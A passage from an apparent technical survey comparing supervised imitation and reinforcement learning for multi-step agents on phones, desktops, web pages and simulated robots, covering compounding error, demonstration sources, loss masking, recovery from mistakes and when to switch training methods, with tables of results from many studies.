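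The agent therefore loses 3.7 of its 20 steps on average. The general bound is looser, at 0.02 × 20² = 8 steps. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 steps. Doubling the task to 40 steps doubles this loss to 0.8 steps, but it raises the worst-case loss from 3.7 to 12.8 steps.

The standard remedy within imitation learning is Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) analyses. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the learner attempts the task, an expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. The phone agent's training data would then include an example of how to leave the alarm clock.

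According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), DAgger replaces $H^2$ in the bound with $\mu H$, where $\mu$ is the largest loss one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately. If a wrong tap loses at most two steps, the figure for the 20-step task falls from 8 to 2 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.8, assuming the learner's error rate is still 2% in the states it reaches on its own. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives guarantees for a version of DAgger that uses the same logarithmic loss as SFT.

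The improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If a tap sends an email to the wrong person, no later action can undo it, and $\mu$ may be as large as the whole remaining task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can beat the $H^2$ bound in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert during its own attempts.

Like DAgger, online RL trains the policy on states the policy itself reaches. But DAgger supplies the correct action in those states, whereas RL supplies a score, so the agent has to find out by trial and error how to recover from a mistake. DAgger's bound therefore doesn't apply to RL, and only experiments can show whether RL teaches an agent to recover.

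### Early experiments on whole vision-language models

In 2024, Zhai and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used RL to train an entire vision-language model on multi-step tasks. They started every RL run from a checkpoint already trained with SFT on the same task, so that the model could follow instructions reasonably well from the start. They nevertheless describe their method as fine-tuning the model directly with RL.

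RL raised average success on four number and card games from 18.4% to 45.5%. Success rose most, from 24.8% to 89.4%, in a simple game of moving a number along a line to a target. In a two-card puzzle, it rose from 23% to 50%. In the four-card version, it stayed near zero, at 2.6% before RL and 2.3% after. Most failures there came from misread cards or faulty reasoning, and the policy may have produced too few correct formulas for RL to reinforce.

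Average success in ALFWorld, the simulated household, rose only slightly, from 17.7% to 21.7%. Success rose from 0% to 18.8% on tasks that involve cooling an object, but fell from 28.6% to 18.0% on tasks that involve placing two objects. All the RL figures are the highest points on the training curves, so they somewhat overstate performance.

The reasoning text mattered a great deal. When Zhai and colleagues trained the model to output only actions, its average on the four games reached just 24.3%.

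### Changed rules and changed images

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison of the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They first trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each.

One task is a card game in which the model must combine four card values into a formula that equals 24. The other is navigation, where the model follows written directions through street photographs. Both tasks also have a text-only version. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the new rule. To test visual changes, the researchers trained the model on black suits and tested it on red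 ones, or trained it on routes in New York and tested it on routes around the world.

| Change at test time | Shared start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, text (single steps) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, images (single steps) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
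| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Every score rose with RL and fell with more SFT, but under the changed rules, most of the gap between the two comes from abilities that SFT destroyed. The text navigator could already use "left" and "right" before either kind of further training. RL then raised its score by 11 points, while more SFT lowered it by almost 80. In the card game, RL added only 3 to 3.5 points under the new rule.

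The navigation scores for changed direction words count single steps. With images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the new rule. The test in new cities counts whole routes, but only 18 of them. Its percentages correspond to 3 completed routes at the start, 2 after more SFT and 14 after RL, so the gain from RL is substantial, but the drop after SFT is only one route.

Retrying also contributed to the result. During RL, the model could try again after a checker marked its answer wrong. On the text version of the card game, RL improved the score under the new rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it had one.

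Chu and colleagues also found that RL made the model better at reading the cards, while SFT made it worse. They attribute the improvement to a reward based on outcomes. But in the image version their reward also deducts 1.5 points when the model misreads the cards, which trains recognition directly.

RL needed SFT in these experiments, despite the paper's title. Without it, every RL run on the text card game failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker couldn't use. Too much SFT caused a different failure. One navigation checkpoint had overfitted so badly that it chose the right action less than 1% of the time under the new rule. RL did not fix this, and the model kept using compass directions, which is unsurprising because RL training used only compass directions and so never rewarded the alternative.

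### Robots that miss their grasp

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, also known as RL4VLA. They used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, to control a simulated robot arm that picks up an object and puts it on a plate. The SFT version trained on 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion planner. The researchers tried up to 64,000, but performance levelled off at about 16,000. The RL version had a warm start of only 140 demonstrations, followed by PPO with a small reward for holding the object and a larger one for placing it.

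They then tested both policies under three kinds of new conditions. The vision tests changed the table or overlaid textures on the image. The semantics tests used new objects, new receptacles or new wordings, or added a second object to choose from. The execution tests changed the object's position or the arm's starting pose, or moved the object during the attempt. The results table shows each policy's average success rate for each kind of test. The last two columns show that average divided by the policy's success rate under training conditions.

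| Conditions | SFT success | RL success | Share kept, SFT | Share kept, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| Vision (5 tests) | 64.2% | 76.6% | 82% | 82% |
| Semantics (7 tests) | 54.0% | 72.8% | 69% | 78% |
| Execution (3 tests) | 39.8% | 78.3% | 51% | 83% |

The two policies differ by almost 16 points under training conditions in the detailed results of Liu and colleagues, who call them comparable. Liu and colleagues also describe RL as no better than SFT on vision. This is true of the share of performance that each policy keeps, but RL succeeds more often in all five vision tests.

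The execution results are the clearest sign that RL reduces compounding error. When the object moved during the attempt, the SFT policy succeeded 28.6% of the time and the RL policy 74.5%. In recordings, the SFT policy continued as if the object had not moved, while the RL policy went back for it. Liu and colleagues think this is because the demonstrations contained no such cases. RL attempts also covered much more of the workspace than the planner's paths. Even under training conditions, the SFT policy grasped the object in 92% of attempts but finished only 78%. The RL policy failed far less often after the grasp, grasping the object in 97% of attempts and finishing 94%.

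Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their comparison uses only one kind of demonstration. Four times as many demonstrations from the same planner didn't help, but demonstrations in which the planner started from awkward poses or recovered from staged mistakes might have. The study also covers only one type of task and uses no physical robot.

### Single clicks and whole routes through an app

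*GUI Exploration Lab* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, single-turn RL and multi-turn RL for agents that operate screens. The agents worked in a simulated app whose screens form a tree, with randomly chosen icons that lead from one screen to another. A typical instruction is to get from page 0 to page 6. After SFT, single-turn RL trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one step at a time from recorded routes. Multi-turn RL let the model click its own way through the app and gave it a reward of 1 if it reached the target.

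| Test | SFT | Single-turn RL | Multi-turn RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps, familiar part of the app | 98.9 | 97.6 | 67.3 |
| Recorded steps, held-out part | 55.5 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| Live tasks, one attempt | 14.3 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Live tasks, at least one success in five | 20.9 | 22.3 | 25.2 |
| Live seven-step tasks, at least one success in five | 1.3 | 3.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement on the held-out part came from single-turn RL, in which the agent never sees the results of its own clicks. Multi-turn RL helped mainly on long routes. With one attempt, single-turn RL did better on tasks of two to four steps, and multi-turn RL did better on tasks of five to seven. We would expect this pattern if errors compound, though success rates on long routes are very low for all three. In one example, the multi-turn agent made a wrong turn at its fourth click, backtracked and still reached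 the target.

Multi-turn RL scored about 30 points lower on the familiar part of the app. Yan and colleagues see this as a sign that it avoided overfitting. But the agent may equally have forgotten some of the connections it had memorised, or taken unrecorded routes, which this test would count as errors.

The SFT data included every single-step connection in the app, even those in the held-out section, so only the longer routes there were new. When Yan and colleagues replaced the icons with unfamiliar ones, all three agents fell to between 32% and 35%, and RL's lead over SFT shrank to about one percentage point. RL had helped the agent use what it knew about the icons, but not guess where a new icon leads.

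The ranking was the same on real interfaces, but the margins were small. After further training on 24,000 examples from real interfaces, the agents solved 15, 17 and 18 of the 116 phone tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark (12.9%, 14.7% and 15.5%). RL also improved Xu and colleagues' phone agent.

### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT inherently memorises. They cited an experiment in which SFT still did worse under the new rule after they added failed attempts and the checker's messages to the card-game demonstrations. But this experiment varied the attempts, while the rule in the demonstrations seems to have stayed the same.

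Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the rule instead. They trained text-only models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They first reproduced the failure with a model trained to answer "up", "down", "left" and "right", which scored almost zero when the prompt specified numbers. Then they changed the test so that the prompt still specified numbers but the game accepted only the original words. The model did about as well as in training, so it could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction. That part of the prompt had never changed during training, so nothing in training had required the model to use it.

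To help the model handle new direction words, Lin and colleagues chose four random words for the directions in each training example and explained them in the prompt. This greatly improved results with new direction words, with little loss of performance in the original game. They also tried regularised SFT, which keeps the model close to its starting point. It helped with changed instructions, but less than varied prompts did, and it could slightly reduce performance on the original and harder puzzles.

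Varied prompts didn't teach the models to solve harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes, so Lin and colleagues also added demonstrations with written reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL. The reasoning came from a model they had first trained on each task with RL, so the results show that SFT can pass on a general skill that RL helped to develop.

The amount of data also affects how SFT compares with RL. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained text-only models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per question did worse, but RL had trained on eight answers per question. With the same number, about 138,000 in total, SFT caught up with RL, even though 98,000 of those answers had wrong final results. Such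 answers may still contain useful steps. SFT did better than RL when 90% of its answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, so here too the best demonstrations came mostly from RL.

Hou and colleagues found that larger datasets contain more of the rare solution methods, and that models trained on them use these methods more often on other tasks. Part of the original gap may simply come from how answers were formatted. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the RL model scored 45.7%, while the model trained with SFT on one answer per question from the larger model scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably couldn't read many of the SFT model's answers.

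*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) extends the argument about data to vision-language models and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap with RL. These replies show that the slogan is not a general law. SFT memorises whatever stays constant in its demonstrations, but it can generalise when they vary in the right ways. For long tasks, the demonstrations also need to include states that the agent's own mistakes lead to. These states are hard to list in advance, but RL produces them automatically as the agent acts.

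### What reinforcement learning does not supply

RL can combine familiar steps in new ways, as when the screen agent learned to backtrack, but it cannot reinforce an action that the policy never tries. It also offers no direct incentive to learn things that its training tasks don't require. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports an example with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, in a simulator. After imitation, the model was trained with PPO, which rewarded success on the training instructions and scenes. Its scores on two sets of altered tasks, called Swap and Task, stayed within 4 points of their pre-RL levels. The policy could try new movements during RL, but nothing in its training required it to respond to the changes in those tests. Altering the demonstrations before RL improved these scores, and the gains largely remained afterward, although RL reduced some of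 them on the longest tasks.

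## How are the demonstrations made and taught?

Demonstrations come from people, scripted planners, stronger models and the agent's own successful attempts, and many developers combine several of these. Developers also choose which parts of each demonstration the model should learn to reproduce. MobileRL, the phone-agent study by Xu and colleagues, is a good example because it reports a score after every training stage.

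### From recorded taps to written reasoning

Xu and colleagues found that online RL straight from a base model took too long, so they began with SFT on about 98,000 recorded steps. About 62,000 came from their own collection, which combines recordings of people with successful attempts by models. The rest came from AndroidControl, a public dataset of phone tasks. These recordings contain actions but no reasoning, so the model learned to choose actions directly from the screen.

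The second stage adds reasoning. A recording of someone's taps doesn't show what the person was thinking, so Xu and colleagues generated the missing reasoning. For each recorded step, a general model wrote several candidate thoughts, each ending in an action. The researchers kept only the candidates whose action matched the recorded one and trained a first reasoning model on them. That model proposed new candidates, and the best matching ones went into the next round of training. The final set had about 24,000 steps.

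Suppose the recorded action is a tap on PM. A candidate that notes the event is at 3 pm and taps PM passes the test, and one that taps AM fails. But a candidate that taps PM for a bad reason also passes, because the test compares only actions. If no candidate matches the recorded action at a step, the method yields nothing for that step, so the hardest decisions are probably underrepresented. Repeating the process with a better model should recover some of them.

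### Reinforcement learning with replay and task removal

Online RL then used 2,000 training tasks from AndroidWorld, where a program checks the outcome. One of the two models also trained on 1,103 tasks from AndroidLab, another collection of phone tasks. A vision-language model judged the AndroidLab attempts, and it was 86% accurate on 1,000 attempts with known outcomes. Xu and colleagues used GRPO with 16 attempts per task and added replay, task removal and a bonus for short solutions.

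For replay, the software stores the attempts with the highest advantages and mixes them into later updates. This favours successes on hard tasks, because GRPO gives rarer successes higher advantages.

Removing tasks that the agent keeps failing saves emulator time. If every attempt at a task fails in two consecutive passes through the training set, the software samples that task less often for three passes and then drops it permanently. Some of the dropped tasks will be ones the agent can occasionally complete, because an agent with a 1% success rate on a task has a 72% chance of failing all 32 attempts in two passes.

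The bonus gives shorter successes a higher reward. With the settings Xu and colleagues chose, a successful attempt's reward is the length of the shortest success in its group divided by its own length. If the shortest success took 10 steps, a 15-step success earns 0.67. As a side effect, a group in which every attempt succeeds can still be informative, because attempts of different lengths earn different rewards.

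The table shows success rates in percent after each stage, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.1V.

| Stage | AndroidWorld, Qwen | AndroidWorld, GLM | AndroidLab, Qwen | AndroidLab, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| SFT on actions | 50.2 | 48.1 | 36.9 | 42.7 |
| SFT with reasoning | 56.8 | 66.2 | 38.7 | 45.0 |
| Online RL | 72.0 | 80.2 | 42.5 | 53.6 |

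The two SFT stages account for about two thirds of Qwen's total gain on AndroidWorld and four fifths of GLM's. GLM started from a base version and Qwen from an instruction-tuned one, so part of GLM's 40-point jump in the first stage probably comes from learning to answer in the required format. Reasoning helped far more on AndroidWorld than on AndroidLab.

RL added about 15 points on AndroidWorld for both models. The training tasks use the same templates as the 116 test tasks, with different contents and starting states, so the gain partly reflects practice on very similar tasks. But GLM's AndroidLab score also rose by 8.6 points, even though its RL used only AndroidWorld tasks, so some of what it learned must apply more widely.

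One test task was to create a weekly event from 14:00 to 15:00. The agent trained only on actions set the end time to 16:00. The agent trained with reasoning skipped a step and also got the duration wrong. Only the agent trained with RL got everything right.

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the RL method one at a time, using Qwen and AndroidWorld tasks only.

| Version | AndroidWorld success |
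|---|---|
| SFT only, no RL | 56.8% |
| Full RL method | 71.1% |
| Without replay | 63.6% |
| Without the bonus for short solutions | 69.1% |
| Without replay or the bonus | 58.5% |
| Without task removal | 64.8% |

Without replay or the bonus, training collapsed after about 30 updates and ended barely above the SFT score. Replay seems to matter more, since removing the bonus alone lowered the score by only 2 points, or about two tasks. The run without task removal was still improving when it stopped after 100 updates, so more training might have narrowed that gap.

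RL slightly lowered accuracy on AndroidControl's recorded steps. When the prompt gave only the overall goal, GLM's score fell from 77.5% to 73.9% and Qwen's from 72.8% to 71.3%. When the prompt described each step, GLM lost 1.6 points and Qwen lost 0.5. AndroidControl was part of the SFT data but not of the RL tasks, so the agents may have forgotten some of it, or learned other valid routes that this test counts as errors. AndroidControl's labels are also unreliable. *GUI-Libra*, a study of phone and web agents by Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that roughly 20% of the dataset's action types and coordinates are wrong.

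### Where demonstrations come from

The sources differ in cost, the tasks they can cover, and how closely the demonstrations resemble what the agent would have done itself.

| Source | Main cost | Coverage | Distance from the agent's own behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Working time for every recording | Any task people can do | Usually large, since people explore screens and explain themselves differently |
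| Scripted planner | Programming, and a simulator that gives exact object positions | Only the tasks someone has programmed | Usually large, with direct paths and few mistakes |
| Stronger model | Computing or access fees, and a way to check success | Tasks the stronger model can do | Smaller if both models use the same prompts and action format |
| The agent's own successes | Computing, including for failed attempts | Tasks the agent sometimes solves already | Small |

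A demonstration can only teach a new skill if it differs from what the agent would already do. For example, FactAgent's training on its own successes added stability but no skill. But demonstrations that differ a lot also change the model more, which can damage skills it already has.

*ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest direct comparison between human and model demonstrations. The starting model, the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5, solved 26.3% of OSWorld's desktop tasks. SFT on AgentNet, a set of 22,500 human recordings, lowered its score to between 8% and 10%, while SFT on 93,000 attempts by Kimi-K2.5, a stronger vision-language model, raised it to 45.0%.

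The second run was much longer, with about 4,800 updates instead of 750. But in a separate test with about 700 updates, training on an unselected sample of the Kimi data still gave 27.3%, so the amount of training can't explain the whole gap. The Kimi data's closer match to the benchmark probably explains much of it. Nearly half of the labelled Kimi attempts use LibreOffice, which features heavily in OSWorld, and some start from desktop configurations supplied with OSWorld. Most AgentNet recordings come from Windows or Mac computers. The Kimi attempts are also longer and rely more on the keyboard, which is less error-prone than clicking on small targets. The experiment therefore shows that one dataset suited this agent and benchmark much better than another, but it provides little evidence about whether models generally make better demonstrators than people.

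Jung and colleagues had Kimi propose a goal before each attempt, along with conditions that had to hold, such as a certain file being on the desktop. For part of the data, they used a second prompt to have Kimi check each condition and reject impossible goals. Each training example presents the history in the same layout that the trained agent will see, with the three latest screenshots in full and older steps as text. The outcome check is the weak point because Kimi itself declares whether an attempt succeeded.

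Other developers use separate checks. *RecreationWorld* (2026) describes training on 35,000 attempts by Qwen3.8-Max to rebuild an application after exploring a running copy. Programs compared the behaviour of each rebuilt application with the original, and only high-scoring attempts went into the SFT data. Far smaller sets are also common. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) uses 1,496 selected attempts for SFT on browser tasks. It also gives the cost of preparing tasks for RL, which papers rarely report. Creating and testing one computer-use task with a reliable checker took an average of 21.3 minutes and cost $6.12. At that rate, a thousand tasks would cost about $6,100, excluding the cost of running the agent.

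Demonstrations from a stronger model leave out tasks that model fails, but the agent can learn some of them through RL. In *RoboHarness-RL*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model to control simulated robot arms by calling tools for perception, planning and movement. Their teacher, GPT-6 Astra, failed all 21 attempts to put the left moka pot on a stove, so the SFT data had no example of that task. The agent failed all ten tests of the task after SFT but passed seven after RL. Demonstrations of other tasks had taught it the tools and basic movements, and it apparently learned the rest by exploring during RL.

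### Thinking aloud and live correction in UI-TARS-2

ByteDance, the company behind UI-TARS, found it nearly impossible to reconstruct people's original thoughts from a recording. Its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how people instead think aloud while working on their own computers. Software transcribes the speech, a language model tidies the text, and the pipeline matches it to the clicks. Some participants are experts. Others are novices, who have to explore, make mistakes and look things up, so their recordings show how someone works out an unfamiliar task. Xu and colleagues don't have to reconstruct anyone's thoughts, because they need only a plausible argument for the recorded action.

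The think-aloud recordings go into continual pre-training, a broader stage before SFT. For SFT, ByteDance has people correct the agent live. At each step, the latest version of the agent proposes a thought and an action, and a person either accepts them or replaces them with better ones. This resembles DAgger, with a person as the expert.

On-policy data come from the situations the current agent would reach. These data are only partly on-policy, though ByteDance calls them strictly so. When someone replaces a wrong tap, the agent never gets to the screen that the tap would have opened. Live correction therefore gives many examples of avoiding a mistake but fewer of recovering from one.

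After RL, the agent produces new attempts for the next round of training. Those that pass a quality check join the SFT data, and the others go into continual pre-training. As the agent improves, more of its attempts pass. In the final round, RL raised the score on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 website tasks, from 83.7% after SFT to 88.2%. The SFT score already includes some of the benefit of RL, because agents trained with RL in earlier rounds generated part of the data. The comparison therefore understates RL's contribution over the whole process, and it doesn't measure how much the think-aloud recordings or live corrections helped.

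*CUA-Master* (2026), a more recent recipe for computer-use agents, also repeats SFT on a growing collection of verified attempts. Each round restarts from the same base checkpoint and trains on all the data collected so far, to prevent the model from drifting over successive rounds. Online RL begins once further SFT rounds bring little improvement.

### Which tokens the model learns from

A training example contains much more than the response the model should learn. In RoboHarness-RL, the context for one response on the RoboTwin benchmark averages 22,800 tokens, including tool descriptions, camera images and a record of earlier steps. Li and colleagues compute the loss only on the teacher's response, a practice called loss masking, so the model receives the context as input but is not trained to predict it.

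A general form of the SFT loss gives each token a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the token at position $i$ in the example, including its context, and $w_i$ is its weight. Li and colleagues set $w_i$ to 1 for tokens in the teacher's response and 0 for all others. Without this masking, most of the loss would come from text that the agent never has to write, such as tool outputs.

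Each model call becomes a separate example, so 781 successful attempts on LIBERO-Pro, the other benchmark, yielded 25,210 examples. Li and colleagues left out responses that the software rejected or whose tool calls it refused. If the software refuses the teacher's request to move the arm outside its permitted area and the teacher then chooses a nearer point, the refused call gets a weight of 0 and the corrected call a weight of 1. A record of the refusal remains in the context of the corrected call, so the student learns what to do after such a refusal but not to make the bad request.

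The teacher and the student also see different instructions. On RoboTwin, the teacher's tool descriptions run to 65,000 characters and the student's to 16,700. Li and colleagues pair each teacher response with the shorter context the student would have had at that point. The student therefore sees the same kind of context in training as in use, but it has to learn from the examples what the teacher could read in its instructions.

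Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised success from 20.0% to 31.2% in RoboTwin's standard scenes, and from 1.8% to 57.8% on LIBERO-Pro. Reinforcement learning then raised these figures to 44.0% and 73.3% without further demonstrations. The teacher had succeeded in about 88% of its completed attempts on each benchmark, so SFT passed on only part of the teacher's ability. All of these results come from simulation.

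### Long reasoning and inaccurate clicks

Even with masking, developers must choose how much weight to give the reasoning within the response. In GUI-Libra, Yang and colleagues found that SFT on long reasoning made an agent worse at grounding, which means finding the right place to click.

Yang and colleagues' dataset has 81,000 steps with an average of 210 tokens of reasoning each, compared with at most 85 in the earlier datasets they list. On the grounding test ScreenSpot-v2, accuracy fell as responses got longer. The added length may not have caused the drop, since a model may write more when the target is hard to find. They therefore trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same steps with and without the reasoning. Grounding accuracy fell slightly after training without the reasoning and much more after training with it.

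The number of tokens is a likely explanation. If a response has 210 tokens of reasoning, 10 for the click coordinates and 60 for the rest of the action, weighting every token equally gives the coordinates 3.6% of the total weight, although a small error in them can make the click miss.

Yang and colleagues added a copy of every example with the reasoning removed, and they gave action tokens a weight of 2 and coordinates a weight of 4. In the imagined example, the coordinates then get 10.8% of the weight with reasoning and 25% without it, or about 18% on average.

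The table shows the effect on ScreenSpot-v2 accuracy, in percent. A model trained on mixed data can be prompted either to reason first or to answer directly.

| Training | 3B, with reasoning | 3B, direct | 7B, with reasoning | 7B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on long reasoning | 73.4 | – | 79.0 | – |
| Mixed data | 73.8 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 85.6 |
| Mixed data and new weights | 76.2 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 86.8 |
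| The same, followed by RL | 83.4 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 88.5 |

The new weights improved accuracy in both modes, but before RL, accuracy was still 3.4 to 4.8 points lower with reasoning than without it. RL on single recorded steps removed this gap. It gave no credit for a missed click, so the model was no longer rewarded for reasoning that led to one.

Leaving out reasoning altogether would be a poor solution. On AndroidWorld, where the agent has to complete whole tasks, the 3B model scored 13.0% after SFT with mixed data and new weights, but only 5.2% when Yang and colleagues removed reasoning from both training and testing. After RL, the corresponding scores were 25.2% and 12.2%. A model trained with reasoning but told to answer directly scored 18.3% after RL, so the reasoning in the training data helped even when the agent didn't write any. On recorded web steps, by contrast, the SFT model without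 reasoning did better, at 35.2% against 32.0%. Developers who test only on recorded steps could therefore wrongly conclude that reasoning is unnecessary. (These AndroidWorld scores aren't comparable with MobileRL's. Yang and colleagues allow 20 steps per task, and the same Qwen 7B model starts at 7.8% in their tests and 27.6% in those of Xu and colleagues.)

The trade-off between clicking and planning can reappear during RL. When Yang and colleagues added 20,000 pure grounding examples to the RL data of a 4B model, its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder grounding test, rose by 7.1 points, but its score on recorded web tasks fell by 5.2.

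The quality of the steps also matters. Yang and colleagues had another model predict each recorded action ten times and discarded steps where fewer than three predictions matched the label. They also checked whether the recorded click fell inside the element that the reasoning described. Filtering removed about half the data but raised accuracy on AndroidControl by 4.5 points when the prompt gave only the overall goal. A filter based on agreement also removes correct steps that the checking model often predicts wrongly, so it works best where labels are noisy.

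### Mistakes and recoveries

An agent can't learn to recover from mistakes if its demonstrations contain none, but ordinary SFT on demonstrations with mistakes also teaches the agent to make them. If the demonstrator opens the wrong app and then goes back in one of every ten demonstrations, an agent that imitates them perfectly will open the wrong app in a tenth of its attempts.

RoboHarness-RL uses masking to keep a mistake in the context while training the model only on the correction. This is easy when software rejects a call, because the rejection marks the mistake. But a tap on the wrong app is a valid action, so a person or another model has to identify it as an error.

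Recordings from capable teachers also contain few corrections. Li and colleagues excluded only 91 calls (about 1%) from their RoboTwin data and 569 (about 2%) from LIBERO-Pro. After SFT, their agent often repeated a failed call almost word for word until it ran out of turns. About 10% of its calls in standard RoboTwin scenes were pointless repetitions, and RL reduced this to 2.8%. When both agents received a failure report from the same starting position, the SFT agent went on to complete 23.4% of the tasks and the RL agent 33.8%. On LIBERO-Pro, the figures were 42.5% and 57.5%.

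RL thus taught recovery better than this small number of demonstrated corrections did. The reward helped directly by penalising an agent that learned the task was unfinished but kept querying its tools instead of acting. However, the success rates reflect general skill as well as recovery. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes a more direct test of recovery for computer-use agents. The test sets a recovery distance of one or five steps after an error and allows the agent one, three or ten actions to recover.

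Attempts by strong models on complex software contain more natural recoveries. In one of the Kimi attempts collected by Jung and colleagues, a keyboard shortcut for saving an email draft triggers an error message, and the agent closes the message and tries again. Almost two thirds of a sample of 5,000 attempts return to an earlier screen at least once, but many of these returns are ordinary navigation, such as switching between a spreadsheet and a web page. Jung and colleagues didn't test whether the recoveries improved the trained agent.

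Developers can also produce recoveries deliberately. *ReTerm* (2026) does this for text-only agents that work in a command-line terminal. The student attempts a task and fails. The software then restores a saved state of the computer, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continues from there with the student's history in its context. Filtering leaves about 10,000 successful recoveries for SFT. The stronger model follows detailed instructions on how to recover, but the training examples replace these with a minimal prompt so that the student doesn't come to depend on them.

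This method covers situations that live correction tends to miss, because the stronger model takes over after the student's mistakes have already taken effect. The software must be able to save and restore the environment exactly, which is possible with terminals and virtual machines but usually not with a live website or a physical robot. The failures also come from one version of the student, so the recordings become less relevant as the student improves and starts making different mistakes.

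## When should training switch from imitation to reinforcement learning?

Most experiments favour an early switch. The agent needs enough SFT to produce some usable attempts, but RL tends to work better if it starts before SFT is complete. However, these experiments use text-only agents, single-click tasks or a simulated app, and one large study of mathematical reasoning favours a later switch.

To compare switching points, researchers save the model at intervals during an SFT run and start a separate RL run from each saved checkpoint.

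### Web agents that switch at different points

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, using agents that read web pages as text. The teacher was Llama 3.3 70B, and the student was Llama 3.1 8B. They used SFT to train the student on the actions and reasoning from the teacher's successful attempts, then started GRPO from evenly spaced SFT checkpoints.

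The agents worked on two sets of tasks. MiniWoB++ has single-page exercises, such as choosing a date, that take two to five steps. WorkArena has 33 office tasks in business software, such as filling in a form or ordering a laptop, that take three to ten steps. The agents received the page's code or a structured list of its elements and named the element to click, so they never had to find anything in an image.

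The table shows success rates in percent. "New goals" are familiar types of task with different details, and "new tasks" are types that the student never trained on.

| Agent | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| RL only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| SFT only | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
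| SFT, then RL | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Teacher | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 | 64.3 | 42.1 | 55.7 |

RL alone helped on MiniWoB++, where the student already solved about a third of the tasks, but not on WorkArena's new goals, where the student started at only 8%. At that success rate, GRPO probably had few groups with both successes and failures to learn from.

Adding RL to SFT produced the best student in every reported evaluation, but the gain on new WorkArena tasks was only 2.4 points, and each of the two scores has a standard error of 2.0. This student matched its teacher on MiniWoB++ and on WorkArena's new goals, but scored 15 points lower on WorkArena's new tasks.

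A second pair of models, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters, gave the same ranking. In those runs, however, the second stage replaced GRPO with repeated training on the student's own successful attempts, which Vattikonda and colleagues found more stable for Qwen.

### The compute bill

On new MiniWoB++ tasks, SFT alone reached its best success rate after about 11 exaFLOPs of compute (one exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). Runs that switched to RL early reached the same rate after about 6 exaFLOPs, 45% less, and then surpassed it. Vattikonda and colleagues recommend switching early but not immediately.

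Vattikonda and colleagues were more specific in the conference abstract for an earlier version of the study, which was based on 240 training runs instead of 1,370. They recommended using a third of the compute to train on the teacher's demonstrations and the rest for RL.

These figures, but not the higher final scores, depend on how the researchers count the compute used for demonstrations. Their formula adds the compute for running the teacher to every epoch of SFT, or pass through the training data. It also assumes that training on a token takes four times as many operations as reading it. Going by parameter counts alone, each token then takes about 70 units of compute for the teacher and 4 × 8 = 32 for the student. A developer who already has the demonstrations, or reuses one set for many epochs, would avoid most of the teacher's share. SFT would then take about a third as much compute,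 and the switching point that uses the least compute overall would probably come later.

### Reinforcement learning settings that change with the warm start

A fair comparison of switching points must also account for the RL settings, because the best settings for an untrained student may work poorly after long SFT. Testing every combination several times would have taken far too much compute, so Vattikonda and colleagues trained 1,370 configurations with randomly chosen values for ten settings, switching to RL at several points along the SFT run, and analysed the results with a bootstrap.

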